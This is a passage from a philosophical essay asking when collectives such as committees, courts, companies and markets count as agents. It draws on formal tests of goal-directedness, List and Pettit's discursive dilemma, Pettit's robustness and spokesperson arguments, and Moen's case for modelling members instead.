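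To score the devices, they give each possible device a starting weight, ask what probability it assigns to the outputs that the system actually produced, and take the weighted average. This average, M_d, is the device mixture. To score the agents, they work out the best action in every situation for each possible goal. They assume that an agent takes a best action most of the time and another action the rest of the time, and they average over different error rates and over all the goals. The result is the agent mixture, M_g. If an agent and a device are equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule gives

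P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

If the agent mixture assigned the observed behaviour nine times the probability that the device mixture did, the system is an agent with probability 90 percent.

Newton's laws directly predict that a falling stone follows a parabola. If we described the stone as wanting to reach the ground, we would still have to explain the parabola. An agent description is simpler for the network that chose moves for AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. We can say that the network wants to win, whereas a device description of it is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

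Orseau and colleagues tried the formula on a triangle that moves around a small maze containing four coloured balloons. Their devices choose each move from the previous move and the kind of cell straight ahead, which allows about 10^14 fixed rules. Their agents have only four possible goals, one for each balloon. The scores below are in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), and lower is better.

| What the triangle did | Device mixture | Agent mixture |
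|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Headed for the magenta balloon, then turned to the green one | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The straight run gives odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The roundabout trip to the blue balloon gives odds of about 98,000 to 1, even though the triangle wasted 30 steps. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon is hard to reach, so a simple device would be unlikely to get there. An agent model can therefore do well on an inefficient system, so a committee's inefficiency doesn't by itself rule out using one.

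The result for the triangle that changed direction depends heavily on which models are compared. The agent score of 30.30 comes from models that can switch goals partway, with a penalty for each switch. When each agent had to keep one goal throughout, the score was 92.14, and the device mixture predicted the moves much better. Changing which agents the researchers considered turned the same moves from almost certainly an agent's to almost certainly a device's. Similarly, an analyst who assumes that a committee has a single fixed goal could wrongly reject the agent model if the committee's priorities changed with a new chairman.

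For the random moves, the formula gives a 92 percent probability of a device. But a forecaster who gave each of the four directions an equal chance would have scored 138.6, better than either mixture. The formula divides all the probability between agents and devices, so one of them can get a high probability despite predicting poorly if the other predicts even worse.

It also treats the two descriptions as rivals, which is awkward for collectives. We can turn the river committee's bits into odds in the same way, since each bit of lead doubles the odds. After 50 decisions, the agent model leads the member model by almost 49 bits, so it would be all but certain that the committee was an agent. After 400, the agent model trails by 66 bits, so it would be all but certain that the committee was not an agent. The committee hasn't changed, and nobody doubted that it had members with opinions. It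 seems better to treat the result as a measure of which description is more efficient for a given record.

### The gain over chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, treat being an agent as a matter of degree instead of classifying systems as agents or devices. They pick a goal that a system might have. For every level of success at that goal, they construct a model that achieves that level but otherwise behaves as randomly as possible. They then measure how much better the most predictive of these models predicts the system than pure guessing does.

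Suppose a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, and goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time. The best model gives the mouse's choices an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so the mouse scores 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

In a larger test, a program had to cross a grid of 40 squares to reach a corner without going over a cliff, while a wind sometimes blew it off course. As the researchers made more of its moves random, its score for that goal fell from 2.4 nats to almost nothing. They also tested programs that acted optimally, which scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square and 18.9 when it was a region four squares long in each direction. More behaviors achieve an easier goal, so success is weaker evidence that the program was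 aiming for it. Similarly, a central bank that meets its inflation target in years when prices would have been steady anyway gives us little reason to think it was trying to.

The score is zero for any outcome that the system can't affect, which sensibly rules out attributing goals about the weather to a committee. But a system that does as badly as possible at a goal scores as high as one that does as well as possible, because the goal predicts their behavior equally well. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give the first system a negative score.

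For collectives, the measure's main drawback is that it compares an agent model only with chance. A committee could score highly even if a fixed rule, or a model of its members, predicted its behavior better. A high score shows that the agent model has some predictive power, but a comparison with those other models is still needed.

### Any behaviour fits some goal

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) explains why both measures have to restrict which goals they allow. It represents a system's supposed beliefs and goal as an imaginary environment, the world the system takes itself to be in, plus a signal that marks success. The signal exists only in the interpretation, and the system never observes it. We may attribute these beliefs and this goal to the system if its behaviour gives it the best possible chance of succeeding at least once in that environment.

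McGregor and colleagues prove that for any deterministic behaviour, meaning behaviour with no randomness, there is an imaginary environment in which that behaviour is the only best one. They suppose that the system believes it will lose all chance of success if it ever does anything other than what it actually does. Their proof extends the point of Dennett's lectern example to everything deterministic. They present this as a challenge for approaches like that of Orseau and colleagues, because finding behaviour that is ideal for some goal isn't enough to identify an agent.

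One way to meet the challenge is to restrict which goals the analyst may consider. MacDermott and colleagues allow only goals about outcomes in the world, not goals about the system's own actions, and Orseau and colleagues allowed only four goals in their maze. Another way is to penalize longer goals. The goal of voting exactly as the river committee voted on 50 occasions would take about 50 bits to state, so after the penalty it would score no better than guessing. McGregor and colleagues admit that their framework provides no way to tell useful attributions from useless ones, and suspect that the answer involves the limits of real agents' memory and reasoning.

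Their framework shows how hard it is to separate beliefs from goals. Suppose a system needs to succeed only once. There is a 90 percent chance that its first step succeeded and put it in situation X, where action A would bring a second success. Otherwise the step failed and put it in situation Y, where only action B leads to success. The system can't tell which situation it is in. It should choose B, because in X it has already succeeded. An observer could easily conclude that it believed it was in Y, which is unlikely. Similarly, a committee that prepares for a deep recession may expect one, or it may think its decision will matter only in a recession. We can't always tell which from the decision alone.

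### Reading beliefs from the inside

If we knew how a system worked inside, we could look for its beliefs there. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) examines whether we can consistently read a machine's internal states as beliefs that serve a goal. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the true state of the world is hidden from the agent. The agent receives signals that depend on that state, and rewards that depend on both the state and its own actions.

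The test has two conditions. First, when a machine whose internal state stands for a belief receives a new signal, it must move to a state that stands for the belief Bayes' rule would produce. Second, its output must always be the best action for its current belief.

They illustrate this with a machine that stores one number between 0 and 1. We read the number as the probability that the hidden state is state 1 rather than state 2. The machine takes the first of its two actions whenever the number is below 0.1188. Suppose the number is 0, which we read as certainty of state 2, so the machine takes the first action. In the problem we attribute to it, this action leaves the two states equally likely, and the first of two possible signals then has a probability of 0.2 in state 1 and 0.6 in state 2. If that signal arrives, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.25 for state 1. The machine's own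 updating rule, which is defined without reference to hidden states, also moves the number from 0 to 0.25. Since this is above 0.1188, the machine takes its second action, the best one for that belief.

The hidden state and the rewards need not exist outside the interpretation, so the machine's beliefs could be wrong about its real surroundings. They only have to change consistently. Biehl and Virgo contrast this with approaches that judge a stance by how well it predicts. An observer who knows the inner workings completely can already predict the machine, and she can use their test to find out whether those workings also make sense as reasoning.

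This method requires that we know the internal dynamics and that the updating follow Bayes' rule exactly. The paper calls the first assumption strong and leaves out approximate reasoning. No real committee would meet these conditions. But committees often record their forecasts and reasons, which give us evidence that their decisions alone don't. We could at least check whether a central bank's inflation forecast moves in the right direction after new figures, and whether its decisions then follow the forecast. If they didn't, we would have reason to doubt that we had found the bank's beliefs, even if its votes were easy to predict.

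### What an intervention adds

Suppose the river committee has always voted to open the gate when the water is high. One analyst explains this by a rule, "open when high", and another by the goal of preventing flooding. If both descriptions are equally short, votes in ordinary weeks give no reason to prefer either, because both predict the same votes. Then engineers reroute the river so that opening the gate floods the town, and they tell the committee. When the water is next high, the rule predicts a vote to open the gate and the goal predicts a vote to keep it shut, so that one vote can show which description predicts better.

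*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) builds on such cases to define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A firm fits this definition because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to prices, but a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

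They use the rock as an objection to the approach of Orseau and colleagues, which is based only on what a system actually does and so could lead someone to mistake a lucky fit for a goal. They add that compression doesn't help when a system has very few possible behaviours, because a single yes-or-no choice can't be shortened. Compression also didn't help with the river committee before its 19th decision, whereas an intervention could be informative immediately.

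In their example, a mouse on ice chooses left or right but slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 90 percent, so choosing right gives the mouse a 70 percent chance of reaching it, and choosing left gives 30 percent. If we move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has had a chance to learn this, the mouse should start choosing left.

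A further intervention can distinguish the mouse's goal from its means. If we make its position irrelevant to getting cheese, the mouse should stop adjusting to how slippery the ice is, because it cared about its position only as a means. But it should still respond to changes in where the cheese is when its position does matter. We could use the same reasoning to tell whether a central bank wanted low interest rates for their own sake or only for their effects.

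Whether a system counts as an agent depends on where we draw its boundary. If a heater started to cool the room, an installed thermostat would carry on as before, so it isn't an agent on this definition. Its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would do this, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. Similarly, a central bank whose founding law tied it to a fixed formula wouldn't adapt, but the legislature that wrote the formula might.

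The collective also has to know about the intervention. If nobody told the river committee about the new channel, a vote to open the gate would show only that the committee was badly informed. Few people can change how interest rates affect prices, so observers of a central bank mostly have to wait for events that do, as when rates are already near zero and prices are still falling.

A more serious limit for this question is that the test separates goals from rules much better than it separates a group from its members. If all seven members want to keep the town dry, each will change his vote when he hears about the channel, and so the committee will change its decision. The procedure that Kenton and colleagues propose for finding agents has a similar problem. It merges a human and a robot assistant into one agent when they share a goal, which Kenton and colleagues regard as an error and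 hope to correct. A second intervention could help. We would replace several members, leave the readings and the committee's instructions unchanged, and see whether the decisions stay the same.

Kenton and colleagues also describe a system that can be modeled as either one agent or two. In a common design for learning programs, a "critic" predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an "actor" uses those predictions to choose actions. A detailed diagram of the program shows two agents with different aims, while a coarser one shows a single agent that pursues the reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both diagrams accurate. By analogy, a committee of seven could be one agent in a coarse description and seven agents in a detailed one.

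MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote *Discovering Agents*, object that its method needs the analyst to mark some variables as "mechanisms", which fix how the others behave, but gives no rule for choosing them. The method identifies the same mouse as an agent when the diagram includes such variables but not when it omits them. Their own measure can give two almost identical systems very different scores if one early choice leads them into different situations. They suggest that applying the measure to behaviour after interventions might fix this, but leave it for later work. If it did, the intervention test would become a demanding prediction test, in which a model must predict decisions made after the world has changed.

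### Levin's test of control

The biologist Michael Levin approaches agency as an engineer would, by asking how we can change what a system does. *Persuadability as a continuum of agency, after Levin* summarises his 2022 definition of persuadability as concerning which tools work best for rationally modifying a system's behaviour. The more persuadable a system is, the less effort and knowledge of its mechanism we need, because the system carries out more of the change itself. To move a rock, we have to push it all the way. We can change a room's temperature by turning the thermostat's dial without knowing the wiring, and we can change a person's plans by telling them that the bridge is closed.

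Sending the river committee a report may be an easier way to change its decision than winning over four members one at a time. If a good report changes the decision no matter who is on the committee, it is efficient to treat the committee as one agent that responds to reasons. This can be so even when a member model predicts the votes better, since a lobbyist may know exactly how all seven members will vote and still find that a report is the easiest way to change the result. But the report may work only because it persuades each member separately, so the committee being easy to influence doesn't prove that it has beliefs of its own.

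### Whether agency is relative to the observer

Orseau and colleagues call their result a subjective probability because it reflects the observer's background knowledge and biases. In the maze experiments, for example, the result for one triangle depended on whether the list of possible agents included any that could change their minds.

The observer's computing power also matters. If we count every possible computer program as a device, one of them takes any goal and works out the best action. The description of an agent as a device would then never need to be longer than that program plus the goal, however long the record of behavior became. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalizing devices for the time they take to calculate. But if agents' planning time isn't penalized, almost anything may then look like an agent, so they propose penalizing goals more heavily to compensate, for example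 by doubling the penalty for a goal's length. The system itself doesn't determine how large these penalties should be. They depend on how hard calculation is for whoever is predicting, and Nozick's Martians would find it very easy.

The other tests also depend on the researcher's choices. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a system may score low because nobody measured the outcome it was aiming for. Kenton and colleagues say that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables we include in the model.

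Which model predicts better depends on the record, the list of models and the resources each model uses, but two observers who agree on these must get the same result, so agency is not a matter of opinion. This relativity is a problem mainly for the constitutive claim that being an agent is nothing more than being successfully modelled as one. If success means beating every available alternative, the river committee is an agent for an observer who has seen 50 decisions but not for one who has seen 400. A defender of the claim could say instead that the agent model only has to capture a real pattern. It still does so at the 400th decision, where it beats guessing by about 202 bits, even though the member model has overtaken it.

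## What makes a group an agent rather than a crowd

An observer who has seen only a few of a committee's decisions can't yet tell whether an agent model predicts its behavior better than the alternatives. But she can ask whether the way the committee works suggests that an agent model should fit it. List and Pettit (2011), in *Group agency*, give conditions for a group to be an agent and argue that some groups meet them and are therefore agents over and above their members.

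### Three standards of rationality

List and Pettit define an agent as a system with beliefs, desires and a capacity to act on them, a definition List also uses elsewhere. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) describes these conditions as necessary and jointly sufficient. List and Pettit illustrate them with a small robot on a table that rolls up to any cylinder that has fallen over and sets it upright. We can credit the robot with the goal of keeping the cylinders upright and with beliefs about which ones have fallen.

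If the robot treats a standing cylinder as a fallen one, it breaks an attitude-to-fact standard, which requires beliefs to fit the world. If it registers the same cylinder as both standing and fallen, it breaks an attitude-to-attitude standard, which requires its beliefs and goals to be consistent with one another. If it registers a fallen cylinder and has the goal of setting it upright but does nothing, it breaks an attitude-to-action standard.

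An agent model works only if the system meets these standards most of the time, though no agent meets them all the time. If a committee ignored its staff's figures, we couldn't infer its beliefs from the information it had. If it held contradictory views, we could derive opposite predictions from them. If it never acted on its resolutions, we couldn't predict its actions even if we knew what it thought.

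People who run to the same shelter in a storm may each meet the standards, but together they have no beliefs or goals that the standards could apply to. A shared goal changes this a little. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) draws on the anthropologist Michael Tomasello's comparison of hunting in chimpanzees and humans. Chimpanzees coordinate their positions when they hunt monkeys, but Tomasello thinks each wants the prey for itself, and after the kill each tries to grab all of it. Human hunters can share the goal of catching a particular antelope, and each knows his own role and his partner's.

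Such hunters have what List calls joint agency, which requires them to agree on only one goal. List and Pettit's group agent, by contrast, has to keep a whole set of beliefs and goals coherent as new questions come up. Spiegel doubts that even such a group is more than individuals who synchronise their intentions, and thinks we can describe the result as a combination of what each of them intends. Whether she is right depends partly on how a group's views relate to those of its members.

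### How consistent people make an inconsistent group

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager showed that a court that decides by majority vote can be inconsistent even when each of its judges is consistent. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, gives the example of three judges who must find a defendant liable if and only if his negligence caused the harm (p) and he had a duty of care towards the victim (q).

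| | p: he caused the harm | q: he had a duty of care | p and q: he is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | No |
| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every judge is consistent, but the majority accepts p, accepts q and rejects "p and q". This happens because A and C accept p, B and C accept q, and only C accepts both. Modeling such a court as an agent gives contradictory predictions. We would expect it to order damages because of its views on p and q, but to let the defendant go because of its view on liability.

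How often this contradiction occurs depends on how the judges' opinions vary. Suppose each judge is equally likely to hold any of the four combinations of views on p and q, independently of the others. Of the 64 possible sets of views for three judges, 6 produce the contradiction in the table, or about 9 percent. With seven judges the figure is about 18 percent, and it approaches 25 percent as the group grows. Real colleagues who have heard the same evidence will usually agree more, so the contradiction should be rarer in any single case.

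But a group that makes many decisions has many chances to contradict itself. Pettit points out that the problem can build up over time, even in groups whose members never agree on their reasons. A town council might vote in March not to raise taxes, in May not to borrow, and in September to build a swimming pool that it can't pay for without doing one or the other. A majority of sensible people could support each decision. Pettit calls this problem the discursive dilemma because it affects any group that has to give a coherent account of itself.

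### Ways to restore consistency

Under a premise-based procedure, the court votes on p and on q, then derives its verdict from the results. Both pass, so the court finds the defendant liable, although two of the three judges think he isn't.

Under a conclusion-based procedure, each judge works out the whole case for himself and the court votes only on liability. The defendant then goes free. The court doesn't contradict itself as long as it has no official view on p or q, but then it can't give reasons for its decision. If it announces the majority's view on each, the contradiction returns.

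The judges could also go on deliberating. If the others persuade A that there was a duty of care, A will find the defendant liable, and majorities will support p, q and "p and q". If they persuade A that the negligence didn't cause the harm, the majority will reject both p and liability, which is also consistent. If nobody changes his mind, they can still notice the contradiction and decide together which majority view to give up. Pettit adds that a group need not give up its conclusion. Courts are supposed to reason from premises to verdict, but another kind of group could keep its conclusion and drop a premise.

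A cleverer voting rule wouldn't remove the need to choose. A theorem that List and Pettit published in 2002 shows that, for linked propositions like these, no procedure can accept every combination of consistent individual opinions, give all members equal weight, decide every proposition by the same rule, and always produce a complete and consistent set of group views. The premise-based procedure decides the conclusion by a different rule from the premises, and the conclusion-based procedure leaves the group's views incomplete. Deliberation helps only if it prevents some combinations of opinions from arising. Letting one member decide everything would satisfy the other conditions but wouldn't give members equal weight.

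A premise-based procedure can even commit a group to something that all its members oppose. Pettit imagines three employees who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy safety equipment. They agree to give it up only if the danger is serious, the equipment would work and each of them could bear the loss. One doubts that the equipment would work, another doubts that the danger is serious, and the third doubts that they could bear the loss. All three therefore oppose the sacrifice, but each condition passes by two votes to one, so the company gives up the pay rise.

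The same procedure can also block what most members want. Suppose a defendant should get a new trial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if the police forced his confession. One judge believes only that the evidence was inadmissible, another believes only that the confession was forced, and the third believes neither. Two of the three favour a new trial, but neither ground has a majority, so the procedure denies it.

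Groups put up with such results when they have to answer for their decisions. Pettit's examples include promotions committees, trusts bound by their instructions and governments bound by their party's programme. Someone refused a promotion will want to know why, and it would be a poor explanation to say that most of the committee opposed it for reasons that don't fit together.

### Why realists take this as support for an agent model

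Pettit calls keeping a group's views consistent at the level of the group "collectivizing reason". He argues that groups that do this have minds of their own, because we can't infer the group's view on a question from its members' views on that same question. He denies that such groups need collective consciousness.

For example, suppose that in a second court, one judge accepts both p and q and the other two reject both. As in the court in the table, the judges are two to one against liability. But if both courts use the premise-based procedure, the court in the table finds the defendant liable and the second court doesn't. An observer who knew only what each judge thought about liability couldn't predict that the two courts would differ.

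This is a problem for the simplest member model, which only counts the members' opinions on the question at hand. A fuller model, which includes each judge's views on p and q and the procedure each court uses, can be used to work out both verdicts without attributing beliefs to either court. List and Pettit accept that a group's attitudes depend entirely on what its members contribute, including how they are disposed to count one another's votes. They deny only that the group's attitude on each question is determined by the members' attitudes on that same question.

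The case for an agent model is better when a group has a history. Suppose the employees had settled the three conditions in three different years, and two of those employees have since retired. An observer who has the minutes and assumes that the company keeps its views consistent can predict that it will make the sacrifice, even if she has never met the present employees. A member model could make the same prediction, but only by including the old votes and the newcomers' willingness to be bound by them, which together amount to the company's beliefs.

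This argument assumes that the newcomers accept the old decisions. If they overturn them whenever they dislike the consequences, we will learn more by asking the newcomers what they want than by reading the minutes. Members can also vote dishonestly on a premise to get the conclusion they prefer. In *Redundant Group Agency*, Moen uses this problem to argue against group-agent realism.

On Pettit's account, people form a group agent by undertaking to reason as a group. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, objects that it is hard to see how a collective could do this unless it were already an agent. One possible reply is that the members take this step as individual agents. For example, a chairman might start holding a separate vote on each premise to save time, and his colleagues might go along with it. After a few years, the group would have a body of consistent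 views without ever having to decide to become an agent.

### Organisations as true believers

The discursive dilemma concerns how a group forms its views, whereas Tollefsen (2002), in *Organizations as true believers*, starts from how outsiders understand the group. Her title echoes Dennett's *True Believers*, and she applies interpretationism to organisations. If having beliefs consists in being well interpreted as having them, and we do interpret some organisations well in this way, then those organisations literally have beliefs. Tollefsen (2002), in *Collective intentionality and the social sciences*, denies that talk of organisations' beliefs is metaphorical or that it describes the attitudes of individual members. Tollefsen (2015), in *Groups as Agents*, adds that certain groups deserve to be held morally accountable.

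The argument needs both of its premises. *Interpreting Organizations* (2002), Tollefsen's dissertation, makes the conclusion depend on "a plausible account of the nature of intentionality", and people who reject interpretationism won't accept her account. In *Collective Belief and the Intentional Strategy*, Kocourek agrees with her that we should apply Dennett's strategy to groups, and says she was the first to do so, as far as he knows. But he thinks that groups can't have mental states in the sense that people do, and that it is only sometimes reasonable to treat them as if they did. He and Tollefsen could make exactly the same forecasts about an organisation, so no forecast could settle which of them is right.

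Her other premise is that the interpretations succeed. Like List, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* treats explanatory success as some evidence that such attributions aren't simply false. But it acknowledges that false theories sometimes explain a lot too, and notes that rejecting the metaphor view doesn't commit someone to believing in a group mind.

Kocourek offers some cases where modeling a group as an agent seems to work better than the obvious alternatives. Suppose criminals learn that someone has told the chief of police about their plans. They say "the police know about us" and expect the police to act. They can't mean that most officers know, because almost none do yet. But their prediction is a good one, because the chief's information can guide what the whole force does.

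In another of his cases, half of a government's ministers are sure that an attack is coming and half are sure that it isn't, and they settle on a moderate increase in military spending. Kocourek says that the government believes an attack is somewhat probable, although no minister believes this. We could test his interpretation by looking at what else the government does. If it believes an attack is somewhat probable, it should also make modest preparations elsewhere, such as storing some fuel. If the spending increase was only a bargain between ministers, there is no particular reason to expect these other preparations, and the belief explains nothing that the bargain doesn't.

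A similar check applies to the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's well-known example of a poetry club, which Kocourek discusses. The members agree that a poem is good, although none of them privately likes it. One wanted to support the poet, another wanted to impress the first, and the rest didn't feel like arguing. Gilbert holds that a group believes something when its members are jointly committed to believing it as a body, so on her view the club believes that the poem is good. Critics reply that the club has only accepted that it is good, because people can accept a claim at will and for convenience, while belief aims at truth and comes in degrees. For an observer, the club's later behaviour matters more than this distinction. Attributing the belief lets us predict that behaviour if the club recommends the poem to other clubs and defends it against criticism, but not if it never mentions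 the poem again.

Outsiders may also make an organisation easier to interpret by treating it as if it has beliefs. *Shaping the Institutional Mind* (Tollefsen, 2025) discusses "mind shaping", the idea that people mould one another's minds as well as read them, for instance by teaching and criticising. If a regulator keeps asking a bank to explain how its lending fits its stated policy, the bank has a reason to make the two match. If it does, its consistency is real, but the regulator helped to produce it.

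### Patterns that survive changes

A collective can also look like an agent by accident. In *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent*, Pettit (2014) therefore requires that the apparent pursuit of a goal be robust to changes in both the members' attitudes and the situation. Replacing members of the river committee and rerouting the river tested for these two kinds of robustness.

Rush-hour traffic can block an ambulance on every street it tries without having the goal of stopping it. The same traffic would block a milk van, and at three in the morning the ambulance would get through. If the ambulance turned into a lane that no commuter uses, no cars would come over to block it. The pattern doesn't survive these changes in the situation. It doesn't survive changes in the drivers' attitudes either, since the blockage would end if they all became anxious to help and found room to pull over. Demonstrators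 determined to stop the ambulance, by contrast, would follow it into the lane and replace anyone who lost heart.

A market is harder to rule out as an agent. When drought ruins the wheat harvest, the price rises, bakers use less and farmers elsewhere plant more, as if the market wanted supply to match demand. Much the same happens after a war, a new tax or many other changes in the situation. But the pattern can break if the traders' attitudes change. If farmers felt sorry for their customers and kept selling at the old price, the shortage would continue, and the market would have no other way to end it. A government grain board responsible for matching supply to demand could instead ration bread or buy wheat abroad.

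Groups and markets differ in degree in how well they withstand changes in their members' attitudes. A market can tolerate great variety in what people want, but no group could survive every change in its members. If everyone at the grain board stopped caring about the job, the board would stop working too. Pettit (2023) includes "individual acquiescence" among the elements of group agency, so he expects members to go along with the group, though their reasons may differ. A fairer test is whether anything in the collective works to restore its pattern of behavior when some members' attitudes threaten it. A board can overrule, persuade or replace a member who won't do the job, whereas a market has nothing that does this in order to match supply to demand.

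This agrees with List's distinction between kinds of collective attitude. An aggregate attitude only summarises individual opinions by a rule such as averaging, while a corporate attitude belongs to a group that acts as a single agent. For example, "the markets expect a rate rise" describes an aggregate attitude.

Robustness also helps with an objection in *Can groups be autonomous rational agents* (Andric 2014), which argues that List and Pettit's theory has the absurd consequence that a car and its driver together are a rational agent over and above the driver. The pair does seem to take in the road and steer towards a destination, but its goal changes whenever the driver changes his mind or someone else with a different destination takes the wheel. A bus might keep to its route through many changes of driver, but then the lasting goal belongs to the bus company.

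### The argument from spokespersons

Robustness is hard to observe, because it concerns situations that mostly haven't happened. In *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent*, Pettit argues that we can get good enough evidence of a group's robustness only by dealing with the group as we deal with people. In practice, this means dealing with whoever speaks for it.

1. A system is an agent only if it robustly pursues goals in light of its beliefs.
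2. We can look for evidence of this in how the system copes with its impersonal surroundings, or in how it deals with other agents as one person deals with another.
3. With a group, evidence of how it copes with its surroundings isn't enough in practice, because its members might be producing the pattern by acting on their own separate attitudes.
4. Dealings with a group through its spokespersons can be enough, because they let us see whether it stands by what they say in its name.
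5. So in practice only evidence of such dealings, direct or indirect, can establish that a group is an agent.

The first premise rules out lucky patterns like the traffic, and few people will object to the second. The third is more doubtful, though it is plausible for most human institutions. We see each of them in only a few situations, usually with much the same people in charge, and we can't rerun a year at a company with different directors. But this limit on what we can observe could be smaller for other collectives.

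The fourth premise is plausible because speech makes it easy to find out what a group would do in situations that haven't occurred. We can ask a bank's spokesman what the bank would do if we missed a payment, instead of missing one to see. He can also promise, on the bank's behalf, a fixed rate for ten years. If the bank keeps that promise after rates have risen and most of its directors have left, the pattern has held despite changes in both the situation and the members. We can check the Federal Reserve's pledge to deliver price stability in the same way.

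A spokesman's words alone don't show that a group is an agent. If a company's founder says what it will do and then makes it happen, we may have learned only about the founder. His promise is better evidence about the company if the company keeps it after he leaves, or if his colleagues hold him to it when he would rather forget it. The speaker doesn't need to be a member of the group. If a company hires a law firm to answer a claim on its behalf, the answer is the company's position and binds the company, even if nobody there understands it.

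Pettit concludes that all the group agents we recognise can make contracts and commitments, as people can, and that they are not just fronts for individuals. Pettit (2023) goes further and lists authorising a voice, constructing a voice and being able to make commitments as elements of group agency itself. A group has to construct its voice because of the discursive dilemma. A spokesman who just reported the majority's view on each question would eventually contradict himself, and nobody could rely on what he said.

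### Secret groups, hypocrites and ants

Suppose four cement firms secretly fix their prices and the cartel makes no public statements. Investigators who see only that prices rise together can't rule out that the other firms are copying the largest one. This supports Pettit's claim that deeds alone are weak evidence of group agency. Then the investigators find a message warning one of the firms that "the group" has agreed on a 5 percent rise and will undercut anyone who breaks ranks. Someone is speaking for the cartel, though only to its members, and Pettit's allowance for indirect evidence seems meant for cases like this.

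If the firms had left no messages, the cartel could still have been an agent. The 2014 argument is about how we can tell that a group is an agent, so a silent group may be one even if we lack good evidence of it. But if having a voice is part of being a group agent, as Pettit's later list suggests, we would have to find some internal equivalent of speech in the silent cartel or deny that it was an agent.

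If a mining company's spokesman promises to protect rivers and the company keeps polluting them, it fails the attitude-to-action standard, at least if we take him at his word. The company may want clean rivers but fail to control its managers, much as a person may want to stop smoking and fail. It may want only profit and use the promise to keep customers. Or its publicity department and its mines may operate so separately that the company has no single view about rivers.

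We can test whether a company wants clean rivers or profit by complaining about its pollution and watching how it responds. If it wants clean rivers, the complaints should embarrass it into acting, even if that costs it money. If it wants profit, it should act only when the complaints begin to hurt sales. If neither prediction holds and the response depends on which office receives the complaint, we would do better to model the offices separately. Pettit's emphasis on dealing with groups is useful here, but we should judge what the company wants by what it does, since it may lie about its aims for profit.

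Ant colonies are the clearest problem for a general version of the spokesperson argument. No ant speaks for the colony, and nobody can make a contract with a colony. But biologists can remove half the workers, move the food, destroy the nest and repeat the trial with another colony, which nobody can do with banks. These experiments can provide enough evidence about how a colony copes with its impersonal surroundings to test for robustness directly. The third premise is therefore reasonable for companies and governments but fails for colonies. List and Pettit's definition of an agent doesn't mention speech, so it allows a colony to qualify if the experiments turn out the right way.

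### A checklist

An observer can apply these criteria to any collective, but some matter more than others. A collective must have goals to be an agent. It may still be an agent without a spokesperson, but we then have to study it in some other way.

| Criterion | What to check | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs, goals and action | Does the whole take in information, aim at something and act? | Shoppers in a supermarket, people running from rain |
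| Attitude-to-fact | Do its views change when the evidence does? | A committee that ignores every report |
| Attitude-to-attitude | Does anything keep its views consistent? | A council that votes on each question and never looks back |
| Attitude-to-action | Does it carry out what it decides? | A debating society that passes resolutions about foreign wars |
| Successful interpretation | Do the beliefs and goals predict anything new? | A poetry club that never mentions the poem again |
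| Robustness to members | Does the pattern survive if members change their minds or leave? | A car and its driver, and probably a market |
| Robustness to situation | Does it find other means when the usual ones fail? | Rush-hour traffic that blocks an ambulance |
| Spokespersons | Does it stand by what people say in its name? | Companies whose offices each go their own way, but also ant colonies, unless experiments can replace speech |

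## The case for modelling the members instead

List and Pettit call members their group's "eyes and ears", because a group learns about the world through them. But unlike eyes, committee members often have something to gain from what the group decides. The philosopher Lars Moen thinks this difference makes group agency redundant in explanation and prediction.

1. We have reason to call a group an agent only if treating it as one explains and predicts its behaviour better than treating it as a collection of people.
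2. Treating it as one works only if the group mostly believes what the available evidence supports.
3. Members who care most about one proposition can sometimes get their way on it by misreporting their views on others.
4. When enough members do this, the group may adopt judgements that they all know to be false.
5. An agent model gives us no reason to expect these judgements, but a member model does.
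6. Nobody knows a reliable way to keep members honest.

Moen borrows his starting point from the realists he opposes. He says that looking at a group's members is taking the physical stance, because people are the group's physical parts. But he predicts what the members will do from their beliefs and desires, so he is taking the intentional stance towards individuals instead of the group.

### A vote on tenure

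In *Eliminating Group Agency*, Moen (2021) imagines three academics who must decide whether to give a junior colleague tenure. They agree that the candidate deserves it if and only if they are both a good researcher and a good teacher. The academics have to give reasons, so they use the premise-based procedure, in which they vote on research and on teaching, and the results determine the decision. Two of the academics, B and C, oppose tenure and care more about the decision than about the reasons.

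| | Good researcher | Good teacher | Tenure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's view and vote | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B's sincere view | Yes | No | No |
| B's vote | No | No | No |
| C's sincere view | No | Yes | No |
| C's vote | No | No | No |
| Result if everyone is sincere | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Actual result | No | No | No |
| Agent model's prediction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member model's prediction | No | No | No |

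An observer who treats the committee as an agent expects it to believe what its members' evidence supports. Two of the three members think well of the research and two think well of the teaching, so she predicts that the committee will grant tenure. An observer who models the members, and knows what B and C care about, predicts that it will refuse.

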